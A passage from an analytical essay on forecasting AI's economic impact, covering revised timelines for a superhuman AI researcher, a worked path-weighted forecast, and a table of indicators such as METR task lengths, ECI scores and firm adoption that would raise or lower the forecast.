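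Lifland and colleagues say their model was probably wrong, because it gave a probability below 4 percent to an event that then happened. They kept the model but used only the simulated paths that match METR's estimates, and they added several simpler extrapolations. The resulting dates range from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Their closeness is limited evidence that they are right, because most of the methods use METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration or figures from Anthropic itself, including employees' guesses about their own productivity. If those figures overstate the speed-up, most of the dates are too early.

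thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks the revisions go in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also argues that forecasters should have revised their dates months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting faster progress. METR's own team, he notes, had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

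These revisions concern what AI will be able to do, so in the worked forecast they mainly affect the path weights. Raising the weight of the accelerating path to 60 percent, with 30 percent for the continued path and 10 percent for the slowing one, increases the total from 9 to 16 percent. Lifland and his colleagues would presumably choose higher numbers for output too, because AI that can do all white-collar work leaves fewer weak links. An economist who used the cautious output values would still get about 1 percent.

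### What would change the forecast

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay in which Aschenbrenner predicted human-level AI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. It also states what evidence would reverse each verdict. A forecaster can grade the four premises in the same way.

| Premise | What to watch, with its latest value | Date | Raises it | Lowers it |
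|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Length of real research tasks at OpenAI that AI completes 80% of the time (16 minutes) | October 2027 | 2 hours or more | Under 50 minutes |
| Persistence | Leading ECI score (167) | September 2027 | 182 or more | 175 or less |
| Output | Software releases by developers using AI, compared with before (1.3×) | End of 2027 | 1.6× or more | Still about 1.3× |
| Output | US labour productivity growth over four quarters (2.1%) | November 2028 | Over 4% | Under 2.5% |
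| Adoption | US firms using AI, by the Census question (22%) | August 2027 | 35% or more | 25% or less |
| Adoption | Quarterly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined ($27 billion) | November 2027 | $81 billion or more | $50 billion or less |

Most of these thresholds come from extending earlier trends. Reaching two hours would require three doublings in a year, while reaching only 50 minutes would mean growth slower than even METR's long-run pace. An ECI score of 182 would continue the recent gain of 15 points a year, and 175 would mean the pace had halved. If adoption follows the logistic curve through the two Census figures, 29 percent of firms would use AI by August 2027, so 35 percent would suggest adoption was speeding up.

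Software releases test the weak links directly, because a rise to 1.6 would exceed the 1.33-fold limit that Demirer and colleagues' elasticity implies for faster coding alone. Productivity covers the whole economy, but it is noisier and also reflects adoption. It grew 3.2 percent in 2024 without an AI boom, so the threshold has to be clearly higher than that.

Some evidence should arrive sooner. ETV Bharat reported that in early November 2026 Sam McCandlish of Anthropic promised the company's own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks". Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. If the company publishes a speed-up factor of 1.9 or more by the end of January 2027, with enough data for outsiders to check it, the accelerating path deserves more weight. A factor of 1.4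 or less would count against that path.

Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6 percent chance, under the author's own definition. If the date passes without such a system, that will be only weak evidence against acceleration, since the accelerating path doesn't require one so soon.

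Suppose the leading ECI score reaches 190 by September 2027. The forecaster might have given this a 60 percent chance on the accelerating path, 10 percent on the continued one and 1 percent on the slowing one. Multiplying these chances by the original weights and rescaling the results to add up to 100 raises the accelerating path from 25 to 76 percent. The forecast for the economy then rises from 9 to 19 percent. But if the Census Bureau has found that only 24 percent of firms use AI, and the forecaster switches to the cautious adoption values, the forecast falls to 8 percent.
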